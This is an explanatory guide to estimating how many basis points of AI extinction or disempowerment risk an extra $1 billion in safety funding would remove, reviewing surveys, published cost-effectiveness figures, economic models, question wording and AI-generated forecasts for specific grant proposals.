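# Estimating how much money reduces the risk of human extinction from AI

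## What the estimate measures and why it rests on judgement

Some AI researchers, company heads and philanthropists think advanced AI could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control over their own future. Donors who share this worry pay for work that might prevent it, such as research into controlling AI systems, advocacy for regulation and training for people entering the field. Many of them want to know how much their money reduces the risk, which is usually expressed as the fall in the probability of catastrophe per billion dollars. Nobody can observe that fall, so the published figures are people's judgements, and they differ by factors of hundreds or more.

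### A difference between two probabilities

The effect of giving an extra $1 billion to nonprofits that work on AI safety is the probability of an AI catastrophe without the money minus the probability with it. A judge who thinks the risk would be 25% without the money (the baseline risk) and 24% with it puts the effect at one percentage point. Both probabilities have to refer to the same kind of catastrophe over the same period, and both have to account for whatever would happen anyway, including other donors' grants.

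The estimated reduction in risk can be negative, because a grant can increase the risk. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults a panel of outside organisations about proposed grants when people disagree over whether they would do more good than harm.

The estimate compares the probability of extinction with and without the donor's billion, but only one of those worlds will exist. Medical researchers handle this problem by treating some patients and not others, which isn't possible with only one humanity. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), distinguishing a 25% risk from a 24% risk would take about 29,000 worlds with the money and another 29,000 without. An effect a hundred times smaller would take roughly 290 million worlds in each group.

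Waiting to see whether humanity survives would reveal very little about whether the money reduced the risk. Suppose humanity has survived to the year 2100. The chance of this was 76% if the money cut the risk by one percentage point and 75% if it did nothing. Someone who began by considering those two hypotheses equally likely should now assign the first a probability of 50.3%.

People who make these estimates also cannot build up a track record. Election forecasters have hundreds of results to learn from, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. A funder can count papers, laws and trained researchers, but must still judge how far any of these lowers the chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told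 CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The effect is the difference between two such guesses, one of the risk with the money and one of the risk without it. This difference is usually much smaller than the error in either guess, but an estimate of it can still be informative because the two guesses largely share the same errors. A judge who cannot decide whether the baseline risk is 10% or 40% may still have a view on whether the billion would remove a hundredth of it.

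### Units

People write the same effect in several ways. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A microdoom, the unit used in the forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms equal one basis point. Each row below shows one effect in four notations.

| Percentage points per $1 billion | Basis points per $1 billion | Cost of one basis point | Microdooms per $1 million |
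|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | $1 million | 100 |
| **1** | **100** | **$10 million** | **10** |
| 0.1 | 10 | $100 million | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | $1 billion | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | $10 billion | 0.01 |

The conversions are averages over the whole $1 billion. If the best projects get money first, the first basis point costs less than the last, so the average will understate how much the first $1 million reduces the risk.

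All these units are absolute. A 10% absolute cut takes a 20% risk to 10%, while a 10% relative cut takes it to 18%. Writers often don't say which they mean. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is correct if the 0.1% is absolute, since a thousandth of eight billion people is eight million. If the 0.1% were a relative cut to a 25% risk, the expected number would be two million.

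### Percentiles, medians and means

The effect is a difference in probabilities, and a careful judge gives a range for it instead of one number. One way to read this range is as the spread of estimates the judge might reach after learning much more, for instance about how hard AI systems are to control or how many good projects lack money.

Suppose a judge thinks these ten values, in basis points per $1 billion, are equally likely: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 180. The median is the middle of the list, here 2. It is also called the 50th percentile, and the 5th percentile is the value that the truth has a one in twenty chance of falling below. The mean is the total divided by ten, here 20, which is ten times the median and larger than nine of the ten values. The largest value accounts for 90% of the mean, and without it the mean of the other nine would be about 2.2. A distribution has a heavy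 tail when rare, very large values account for this much of the mean.

The microdooms post gives a less artificial example. Its model assumes that 350 people working on AI safety together cut the risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the impact. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms and the worker at the 90th percentile averts 269, but the mean is 286. These inputs are generous, but the gap between median and mean comes from the skewed distribution of impact and would remain if the inputs were much smaller.

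### Extinction and existential catastrophe

So far, each judge has been free to decide what "catastrophe" means, and judges differ. The narrow meaning is extinction, with no people left or too few to matter. "Existential catastrophe" is wider. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A world where AI systems run everything and keep eight billion powerless people alive could qualify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds that even specialists don't use the term uniformly.

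Published figures mix extinction with existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for the coming century as a probability of human extinction, but Ord was estimating the probability of existential catastrophe. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which need not kill everyone. In *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, published the same week, CBS News (2026) reports a figure of more than 10% for literal extinction. Axios lists individual estimates from about 10% to 99.99%, and notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society.

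The distinction between extinction and permanent disempowerment matters to a funder because a grant might considerably reduce the risk of disempowerment but have almost no effect on the risk of extinction. Multiplying the reduction in risk by eight billion lives only makes sense for extinction.

### How large is the baseline risk?

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The question covered any cause, not just AI, and respondents interpreted it differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.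 Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The survey's organisers invited these respondents because of their work on existential risk, and people seldom take up such work if they think the risk is tiny. Some respondents also read memos by prominent colleagues before answering. The survey is decent evidence of what the people closest to AI safety funding believe, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

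An older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, used a broader group. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers' summary, reports that few participants changed their minds, despite cash rewards for persuading others. The experts were not a neutral sample either, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that provides much of the funding for AI safety, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

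The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its numbers are best treated as a record of what forecasters thought then. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume very advanced AI by 2070, they more than quadrupled their extinction forecasts, which suggests that their forecasts were low in large part because they expected slow progress. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the forecasts of 22 people from the two camps still differed by more than a hundredfold after they worked together.

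The Forecasting Research Institute now polls a standing panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

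| Who answered | When | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 1% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |
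| Follow-up, "concerned" group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |
| Follow-up, "skeptical" group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
| Standing panel, experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

Part of the spread arises because the estimates cover different outcomes, but the paired rows show that much of it is disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

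The baseline risk limits how much money can reduce it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% cannot believe that $1 billion lowers it by a full percentage point, because eliminating the risk would lower it by only 0.38 percentage points. A higher baseline allows a larger reduction but doesn't guarantee one, since a person who thinks extinction is nearly certain may also think that no grant will change that.

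### What is at stake in 2026

Manifund's forecasts of giving by the main AI safety funders in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. The 2026 total is rough because it counts some money twice where one funder gives through another, and more than half of it is $1 billion from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, for catastrophic risks in general. The next largest item, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it. On these figures, an extra $1 billion would increase the field's budget for the year by more than half, so it would have to pay for many things that nobody is doing yet.

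Whether that is a good use of $1 billion depends on what else the money could do. The microdooms post makes a crude comparison with charity. With eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom of extinction saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000, so AI safety spending matches them if it averts a microdoom for $40 million, or a quarter of a basis point per $1 billion. Someone who believes in one basis point per $1 billion would rate AI safety four times as good as those charities, and someone who believes in a hundredth of a basis point would rate it one twenty-fifth as good. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would favour AI safety enormously. It also compares a cost based on field evidence about health programmes with one based on opinion.

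The estimate also matters for deciding when to give. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The article also cites a rough calculation that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. That figure covers all causes, and AI safety may get a small part. Even so, if AI safety budgets grow several times over, a billion dollars spent later will probably reduce the risk by less. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of total spending, as the microdooms post assumes for the number of workers, a billion on top of $1.85 billion does about four and a half times as much as a billion on top of $10 billion.

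One reason not to spend quickly is that the field may be shorter of talent than of money, as attendees who wrote memos at the February summit broadly agreed. If they are right, a sudden billion might go to weak projects. The later money may not come. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) ties the next wave of grants to stock market listings. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) points out that the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable. Its value also moves with the share price. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

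## Collecting the estimates already published

Published estimates of how far money lowers existential risk range from about 0.001 to 100 basis points per $1 billion, but the figures often measure different things. Some are best guesses of what the money would do. Others are funding bars, meaning the smallest reduction in risk the author would still pay for, or the results of putting made-up numbers into a formula to show how it works. A judge estimating the effect of the extra $1 billion needs to know which kind each figure is, because someone with a bar of 1 basis point may expect the money to achieve 15.

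### Answers to a forum question

The earliest such estimates are at least a decade old. The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, published an early online tool for valuing AI safety work, and David Denkenberger and colleagues later built models comparing AI safety with preparations for feeding people after a global disaster. In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars people would trade for a reduction of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) in existential risk, and more recent authors often start from his question. He defined existential risk as the risk of any catastrophe that permanently costs Earth-originating life more than half its potential value, so the question covered much more than AI.

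Zhang's own answer was a funding bar. He was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if the estimate behind it was resilient, and he leaned towards paying $300 million for urgent work. He leaned weakly against paying $1 billion. Those prices are equivalent to 10, 3.3 and 1 basis points per $1 billion. He started from an unnamed project that funders had recently come to favour and worked out what their change of mind implied. He then adjusted for his own optimism about the project and for the money he expected the field to have.

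Some of the replies estimate what a basis point is worth, not what a grant achieves. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) lists one from a user called Khorton, who multiplied the 700,000 lives in a basis point (with seven billion people alive) by the $5,000 it costs a good charity to save one, and got $3.5 billion. Sempere's own reply at the time, which also measured worth, was upwards of $70 billion. He now suspects that confusing worth with cost has inflated the valuations of many projects. He values a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more, for example, but can get one for under $500.

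In a more useful reply, the writer considered how much losing money would raise the risk. The writer supposed that the effective altruism movement had $50 billion and that the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century was 10%. Losing all the money would raise the risk to 17%, while losing $2 billion would raise it to 10.13%. On these numbers, the $50 billion reduces the risk by an average of 14 basis points per $1 billion, but the last $2 billion reduces it by only 6.5 basis points per $1 billion.

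Another reply shows how much the wording of the question matters. The writer first asked what price felt safe to claim, and guessed that $50 million of well-directed money would buy a basis point of risk reduction. The writer then imagined taking money away from existing work in exchange for a basis point, decided $50 million was too much to give up, and lowered the guess to $25 million. This doubles the estimated effect from 20 basis points per $1 billion to 40.

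### Cotra's floor and the Rethink Priorities default

A much lower figure comes from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the funder had estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, one basis point, or a ten-thousandth of a world, would cost $20 billion, so $1 billion would buy 0.05 basis points.

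The $20 billion estimate was for research into faster responses to new pathogens, not for AI grants. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend its whole budget on the long-term future without resorting to far-fetched projects, and it studied this research because the work seemed robust and could absorb a lot of money. Stein-Perlman (2026) calls the figure a "weak lower bound" in *My cost-effectiveness unit*, and Cotra thought AI work was more cost-effective. Zhang at first read the figure as a funding bar and couldn't reconcile it with his own numbers. The estimate comes to $25,000 per life saved, about five times what GiveWell's recommended charities need.

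Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a calculator for comparing causes. One of its default projects is an "AI Misalignment Megaproject" that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and lowers existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. If this is an absolute reduction, it equals 60 basis points, or 3 to 7.5 basis points per $1 billion. The project has a 2.7% chance of making any difference, and 70% of those cases are improvements, so all of the benefit comes from a roughly one-in-fifty chance of success. When a reader objected that $8 billion should achieve more, Rethink Priorities replied that alignment may be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough to solve without it. The default project illustrates how to compare causes, and Rethink Priorities did not present it as a forecast for a particular grant.

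Redoing the division is worthwhile when copying a figure like this. Sempere converts the same default to "1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M", but dividing $8 billion and $20 billion by 60 gives $133 million and $333 million. His conversion makes a basis point look 83 times cheaper than it is. Dividing by 5,000 instead of 60 reproduces his numbers exactly, but that divisor would be correct if the project cut the risk by 50 percentage points. Anyone who relied on his conversion would conclude that $1 billion removes between 2.5 and 6.25 percentage points of risk.

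Readers were also confused by a model of spending on powerful institutions, such as the Executive Office of the US President. One couldn't tell whether it implied 1 or 100 basis points per $1 billion, because the summary mentioned $100 million a year and the spreadsheet referred to a century. The model's creators confirmed that it was 100. They had assumed a single commitment of $100 million per institution, and they told readers not to trust the absolute numbers much.

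### Figures from 2026

Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, measures grants by how much they improve the expected value of the future. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 40% and a future under AI control is worth nothing. Cutting that chance by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 60% to 61%, which makes the future 1.67% better in expectation. This lets him compare grants that make takeover less likely with grants that improve the world if no takeover happens, but readers who want to know how much a grant reduces risk have to convert his results.

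In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, AI safety nonprofits spend $1 billion in a year and lower the chance of takeover by 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points. Increasing their funding by 1% adds only 0.1% to what they achieve, because the best people and projects already have money. Additional money therefore reduces risk at a tenth of the average rate, or 8 basis points per $1 billion. In another example, a political fund with $50 million adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the US government handles AI safety very well from then on. Handling it that well would cut the risk of takeover by 30 percentage points, so the fund lowers the risk by 3 basis points, or 60 per $1 billion. Stein-Perlman warns that some of these inputs are arbitrary placeholders. He also thinks that average cost-effectiveness is generally 1.5 to 50 times as good as marginal cost-effectiveness, so confusing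 the two could explain much of the gap between published figures.

A mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong gives its author's actual estimates, measured in "equivalents" of preventing AI takeover, which may include other benefits. The post estimates that marginal spending on AI safety nonprofits achieves 15 basis points per $1 billion. Money that donors invest now and spend on computing power once AI systems are rapidly improving AI would achieve about 4, or perhaps 10 if they invest unusually well. The computing power would be used for experiments, training, and running AI systems that do safety research. The post calls the compute estimates very unstable, and donors may be unable to buy the computing power or use it well when the time comes.

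The figure of 15 applies to the first dollars beyond the roughly $1.6 billion that donors will give in 2026 by the post's forecast. Under the logarithmic assumption from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an extra $1 billion would remove about 12 basis points of risk in total.

Results from calculators for a single career need more conversion. One calculator from 2026 combines the size of the risk, how much research can reduce it, the chance that someone else would have done the job and the number of people at stake. With inputs that its creator considers very conservative, one more early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities. If the donation is $3 million and saving a life costs $5,000, this would save 600 lives a year, equivalent to 0.075 microdooms. If the researcher costs $150,000 a year, the effect is about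 5 basis points per $1 billion. The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows, and it assumes that money can produce additional researchers.

### Effectiveness in economic models

Economists need a similar number when they ask how much society should spend on AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, uses this formula for the risk that remains after spending:

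risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, x is the amount spent, and α controls how quickly spending reduces the risk. Since α is hard to think about directly, Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. He sets ξ at 0.5 and considers values from 0 to 0.99, but offers no evidence for any of them.

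The model's best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years if ξ is 0.5, the risk is 1% and half of that risk can be removed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

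The 15.8% seems inconsistent with the paper's valuation of the risk. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, but Jones values removing all of the removable risk at only 0.6 years' GDP. The January 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. If the cost included all ten years, the best level of spending under the baseline assumptions would be zero.

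Jones's assumption about effectiveness also implies a figure in basis points. US GDP is about $29 trillion, and spending all of it would remove half of the removable 0.5% risk. That is 25 basis points, or about 0.001 basis points per $1 billion. Raising the inputs to the top of their ranges (a 2% risk, all of it removable, and ξ at 0.99) gives about 0.03 basis points for the first $1 billion. The best guesses from the forums are more than a hundred times higher. This is only weak evidence against them, because Jones chose his curve to describe spending on the scale of the whole economy, and it leaves out the possibility that the first billion goes to a few unusually good projects.

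*The Economics of p(doom)* avoids the problem by assuming that the spending works. It compares a world with risky AI to one where a good outcome is certain but people give up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever. This gives an amount that society should be willing to pay for safety, but doesn't estimate how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk. Li Gan switches from money to computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain.

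### How far the estimates agree

The table gives the main figures in basis points per $1 billion. It includes the median from Sempere's model of AI safety research, which divides the whole field's assumed effect among the people in it.

| Source | What the money buys | Basis points per $1 billion | Kind of figure | How the author reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, about 2020 | Faster responses to new pathogens | 0.05 | Deliberate floor | Study of one kind of work that could absorb a lot of money |
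| Zhang, 2021 | Grants against any existential risk | 1 to 10 | Funding bar | Extrapolation from one project |
| Forum reply on losses, 2021 | The last $2 billion of a $50 billion pool | 6.5 | Best guess | Imagining the money gone |
| Forum reply with the reverse question, 2021 | AI research, governance and movement building | 20, then 40 | Best guess | Intuition |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | An AI project costing $8 billion to $20 billion | 3 to 7.5 | Illustration | Several probabilities multiplied together |
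| Jones, 2025 | Spending on the scale of US GDP | About 0.001 | Modelling assumption | Author's choice of inputs |
| Stein-Perlman, March 2026 | AI safety nonprofits | 80 on average, 8 at the margin | Illustration | Partly placeholder inputs |
| LessWrong post, mid-2026 | AI safety nonprofits | 15 | Best guess | Personal judgement |
| LessWrong post, mid-2026 | Computing power, bought later | 4, perhaps 10 | Best guess | Personal judgement |
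| Career calculator, 2026 | One early-career researcher | About 5 | Conservative estimate | Several inputs combined, then converted as above |
| Sempere, published 2026 but written earlier | AI safety research | 37 (median) | Benchmark for other grants | The field's total effect, shared among its members |

The estimates in the table use dollars from different years. Stein-Perlman suggests that a dollar for this kind of work in late 2021 may have been worth four dollars at the start of 2026. If so, Zhang's bar of 10 basis points becomes 2.5 basis points in 2026 dollars.

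The highest figure in the table is about 80,000 times the lowest, but the best guesses about additional money run only from 4 to 40. A single author's estimate can have a much wider range than that. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated that preparing to scale up food production in a nuclear winter would cost $260 million per basis point, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, a factor of about 1,200.

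The best guesses probably agree in part because their authors had read each other's work. Sempere reports that Thomas Kwa, who tried to put prices on everything in effective altruism, worked backwards from Zhang's figure. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had anchored on Zhang's $100 million and was surprised by how many good opportunities the post listed. Someone replying to Zhang's original question started from another person's belief that a fund for reducing existential risk was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund, then calculated how much risk the fund would have to remove for this to be true. The result was 3 to 29 basis points per $1 billion, close to the other estimates, although the person who calculated it called the method wrong.

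In September 2022 Zhang added a note to his answer, warning that the numbers were off the cuff and that decisions based on them could cause an information cascade, in which people repeat an earlier guess and their agreement looks like evidence. He found it somewhat reassuring that others had independently reached similar figures, though some people he respected had not. By then he also leaned towards thinking that reducing the risk by a basis point would cost more than he had first suggested.

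The published estimates also come from a small community that takes AI risk seriously, and people who think these grants achieve nothing have little reason to publish a number. The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%. If an estimate of 15 basis points per $1 billion were about extinction alone, anyone who shares that forecast would need to believe that $1 billion removes two fifths of the risk to agree with the estimate.

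For these reasons, the range from 4 to 40 isn't suitable as a 90% range for the effect of the extra $1 billion, and averaging the estimates would give Zhang's guess too much weight. The table is more useful for checking whether a new estimate refers to the same kind of money and the same risk as the figures beside it. Judges who write down their own range before seeing the table will provide more independent evidence than those who start from one of its rows.

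## Writing the question and splitting it into parts

Two judges who estimate how far $1 billion would lower the risk from AI can give answers a hundred times apart without disagreeing about anything, because each has filled in the missing details differently. The question has to fix these details:

- The sum, and whether it comes on top of what the donor would have given anyway.
- Who spends it, and on what. A billion for nonprofits in general will do something different from a billion for computing power.
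- The period. At the 2026 level of giving, an extra $1 billion raises the field's budget by more than half if nonprofits spend it in one year, but by only 18% if they spread it over three.
- What other donors do. If they respond by giving $400 million less, the field gains only $600 million.
- The outcome, such as extinction alone, or extinction and permanent disempowerment together.
- The deadline. With a deadline of 2100, a grant that delays a catastrophe from 2095 to 2105 counts as preventing it.
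- Whether the answer is an absolute reduction or a share of the baseline risk.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* shows how a vague item fails. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods, such as a new AI journalist or think tank, relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from MATS or a similar training programme. Sixty-one people replied, and the blogger kept 50 responses, mostly dropping those from people who failed a comprehension check. Respondents also valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, which put the median price of a researcher at $125,000.

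One of the goods was to "improve US AI policy 5 percentage points". This was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 32.5 good video explainers, on the survey's figures. A commenter found that absurdly low for a government that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that the "5%" was "very badly defined" and had read it as a 5% improvement in the government's competence on AI risk, which is so close to zero that the videos would probably achieve more.

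The survey defined a gain of five percentage points as a shift in the centre of the range of possible US policies from the 50th-percentile outcome to the 55th, ranked by each respondent's own idea of a good outcome. The percentage points therefore measured rank, and the value of moving up five percentiles depends on how much the outcomes differ. One respondent might think the 50th-percentile policy leaves a 25% risk of catastrophe and the 55th leaves 24.9%, while another might think the 55th leaves 23%. The item is worth 10 basis points of risk reduction to the first person and 200 to the second, and nobody can tell from their answers which figure they had in mind.

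A similar item, about improving big companies' safety orientation by 5 percentage points, had the same flaw, and early respondents never saw it because the blogger added it partway through. Commenters on the grantmaking survey couldn't tell whether some items meant a year of a person's work or a whole career, or whether "academics" included PhD students. One commenter worked out what the medians implied, such as that 93 typical policy staff would improve US policy by the 5 points, and thought a couple of the implications sounded very wrong. Respondents might have revised their answers if they had seen these implications before submitting.

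The answers still formed a sensible pattern. Respondents who supported one kind of policy work tended to support other kinds, and the same was true of outreach. This is some evidence that they took the exercise seriously, but it can't show that they interpreted "5 percentage points" the same way.

Survey organisers sometimes misread their own questions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a case from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The organisers asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress, but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20%.

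### The running example

The worked example in the rest of this guide is the following question.

> A single donor irrevocably gives an extra $1 billion to nonprofits that work on AI safety, which spend it from 2027 to 2029. Grantmakers already active in the field choose the recipients, and other donors respond as they realistically would. Without this gift, the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently disempowers humanity before 2100 is 25%. By how many basis points, in absolute terms, does the gift lower that probability?

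The 25% baseline is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It matches the median from the February 2026 summit survey, although that survey covered catastrophes from any cause. Giving every judge the same baseline keeps disagreement about the size of the risk separate from disagreement about what money can do to reduce it.

This is difficult for a judge who thinks the real risk is 2%. The judge could estimate the share of the risk that the gift removes. A share of 0.4% is 10 basis points at the stipulated baseline of 25% and 0.8 basis points at the judge's own. But the share may differ between the two baselines, because a world with a 25% risk probably has more powerful AI or less careful companies, and money might work better or worse there. It's safer to ask the judge for a separate answer at each baseline.

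### Learning of a gift and making one

The wording "does the gift lower that probability" matters because learning that someone gave the money is evidence about the world, apart from anything the money does. Many people would instead ask for the probability of catastrophe if the nonprofits receive the money and the probability if they don't, then subtract. The difference reflects that evidence too, so it can be a badly wrong estimate of the gift's effect even if a judge answers both questions perfectly.

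Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without the gift, the risk is 40% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, which averages 25%. The gift would cut either risk by one percentage point. But much of the field's money comes from people who own shares in AI companies, which would probably be worth more if progress is fast. So suppose the gift has a 60% chance of arriving if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Someone who learns that it arrived should think fast progress is 75% likely and put the risk at 31.5%. Someone who learns that it didn't arrive should put the risk at 20%. Comparing these two estimates would suggest that the gift raises the risk by 11.5 percentage points, even though it lowers the risk by one point.

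For *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an event caused by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model's forecast was 62% if the US legislated a pause in training frontier models before the end of 2026, and 8% if not. According to its written reasoning, a pause was so unlikely (1.5%) that only a severe shock could bring one about, and that shock, rather than the pause, would probably do the damage.

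Even when the decision affects the outcome, the two probabilities can mislead. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* gives the example of a law that is equally likely to raise the chance of some event from 5% to 8% or to 10%. The president will commission a study and pass the law only if it finds the larger effect. Anyone who sees the law pass should then put the chance of the event at 10%. If the president passed it without waiting for the study, the chance would be 9%. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted betting markets as a way to make decisions, calls this kind of problem *Decision Selection Bias*. It applies to grantmakers, who investigate projects and fund the ones that look best, so the record of funded projects reflects how they were chosen as well as what the money did.

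FutureSearch's remedy is to have the forecaster imagine advising the person who is about to decide. The company thinks this works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant facts, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. It bases these conditions on experience of what goes wrong, not on a theory of causation. The running example has a single donor and an irrevocable gift because of these conditions.

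### Forecasts for 18 proposals

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied the method to 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors on 31 July 2026. For each proposal, the company's AI forecaster considered no donation, a partial donation and a donation that met the remaining fundraising goal. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the method looking useful, and nobody can score the forecasts until the end of 2028.

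For every proposal, the outcome was roughly that, by the end of 2028, an outside body such as a government or AI company would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch then set a specific test for each organisation. ControlAI, a campaign group, needed 250 sitting parliamentarians from the European Parliament or non-US G7 countries to appear on its public statements. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism needed two official government proceedings to cite journalism it had supported.

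| Organisation | Partial and full donation | Chance with nothing | With partial | With full | Points gained per $100,000 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $250,000, $1 million | 39% | 54% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Tarbell Center | $50,000, $171,000 | 78% | 79% | 81% | 1.8 |
| PauseAI US | $100,000, $450,000 | 7% | 10% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Transluce | $500,000, $1.96 million | 21% | 25% | 31% | 0.5 |
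| AI Safety Camp | $20,000, $50,000 | 16% | 20% | 26% | 20 |

FutureSearch ranked the proposals by total gain, with ControlAI first at 31 points and Tarbell joint last at 3. The gap between them is much smaller in the last column, which divides the gain by the money. AI Safety Camp is far ahead of both in that column, though its test is different and may matter less.

The first probability for each organisation is for the case where this donor gives nothing but others still may. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* describes Tarbell's outcome as close to settled before any donation. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* reports that Tarbell already has a budget of several million dollars, and that Timaeus, a research group seeking $589,000, has merged into a large new nonprofit. The full donation raises Timaeus's probability only from 46% to 49%.

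A donor therefore has to decide which reactions to count. By default, the forecasts include other funders' responses, so a public $1 million gift to ControlAI gets some credit for encouraging further gifts, which an anonymous one wouldn't do. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the tool's manual, lets users assume instead that no other funder will replace a grant the donor declines, which would make most grants look better. The running example counts realistic reactions because a donor who ignores them may take credit for work that would have happened anyway.

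These forecasts are much easier to check than an estimate of extinction risk, but they don't estimate how much the nearer outcome would change that risk. If 250 signatures would lower the risk by 0.1 basis points, the $1 million for ControlAI lowers it by 0.031, a rate of 31 basis points per $1 billion. If the signatures would lower it by only 0.001 basis points, the rate is 0.31. The study doesn't help a donor choose between those figures. The forecasts also don't count reaching 249 signatures, or influence that nobody records publicly. For example, Transluce makes tools for examining AI systems, and according to the forecaster's explanation, many AI companies and government institutes already use them privately. FutureSearch warns that red flags about an organisation get too little attention if they barely affect the chosen outcome.

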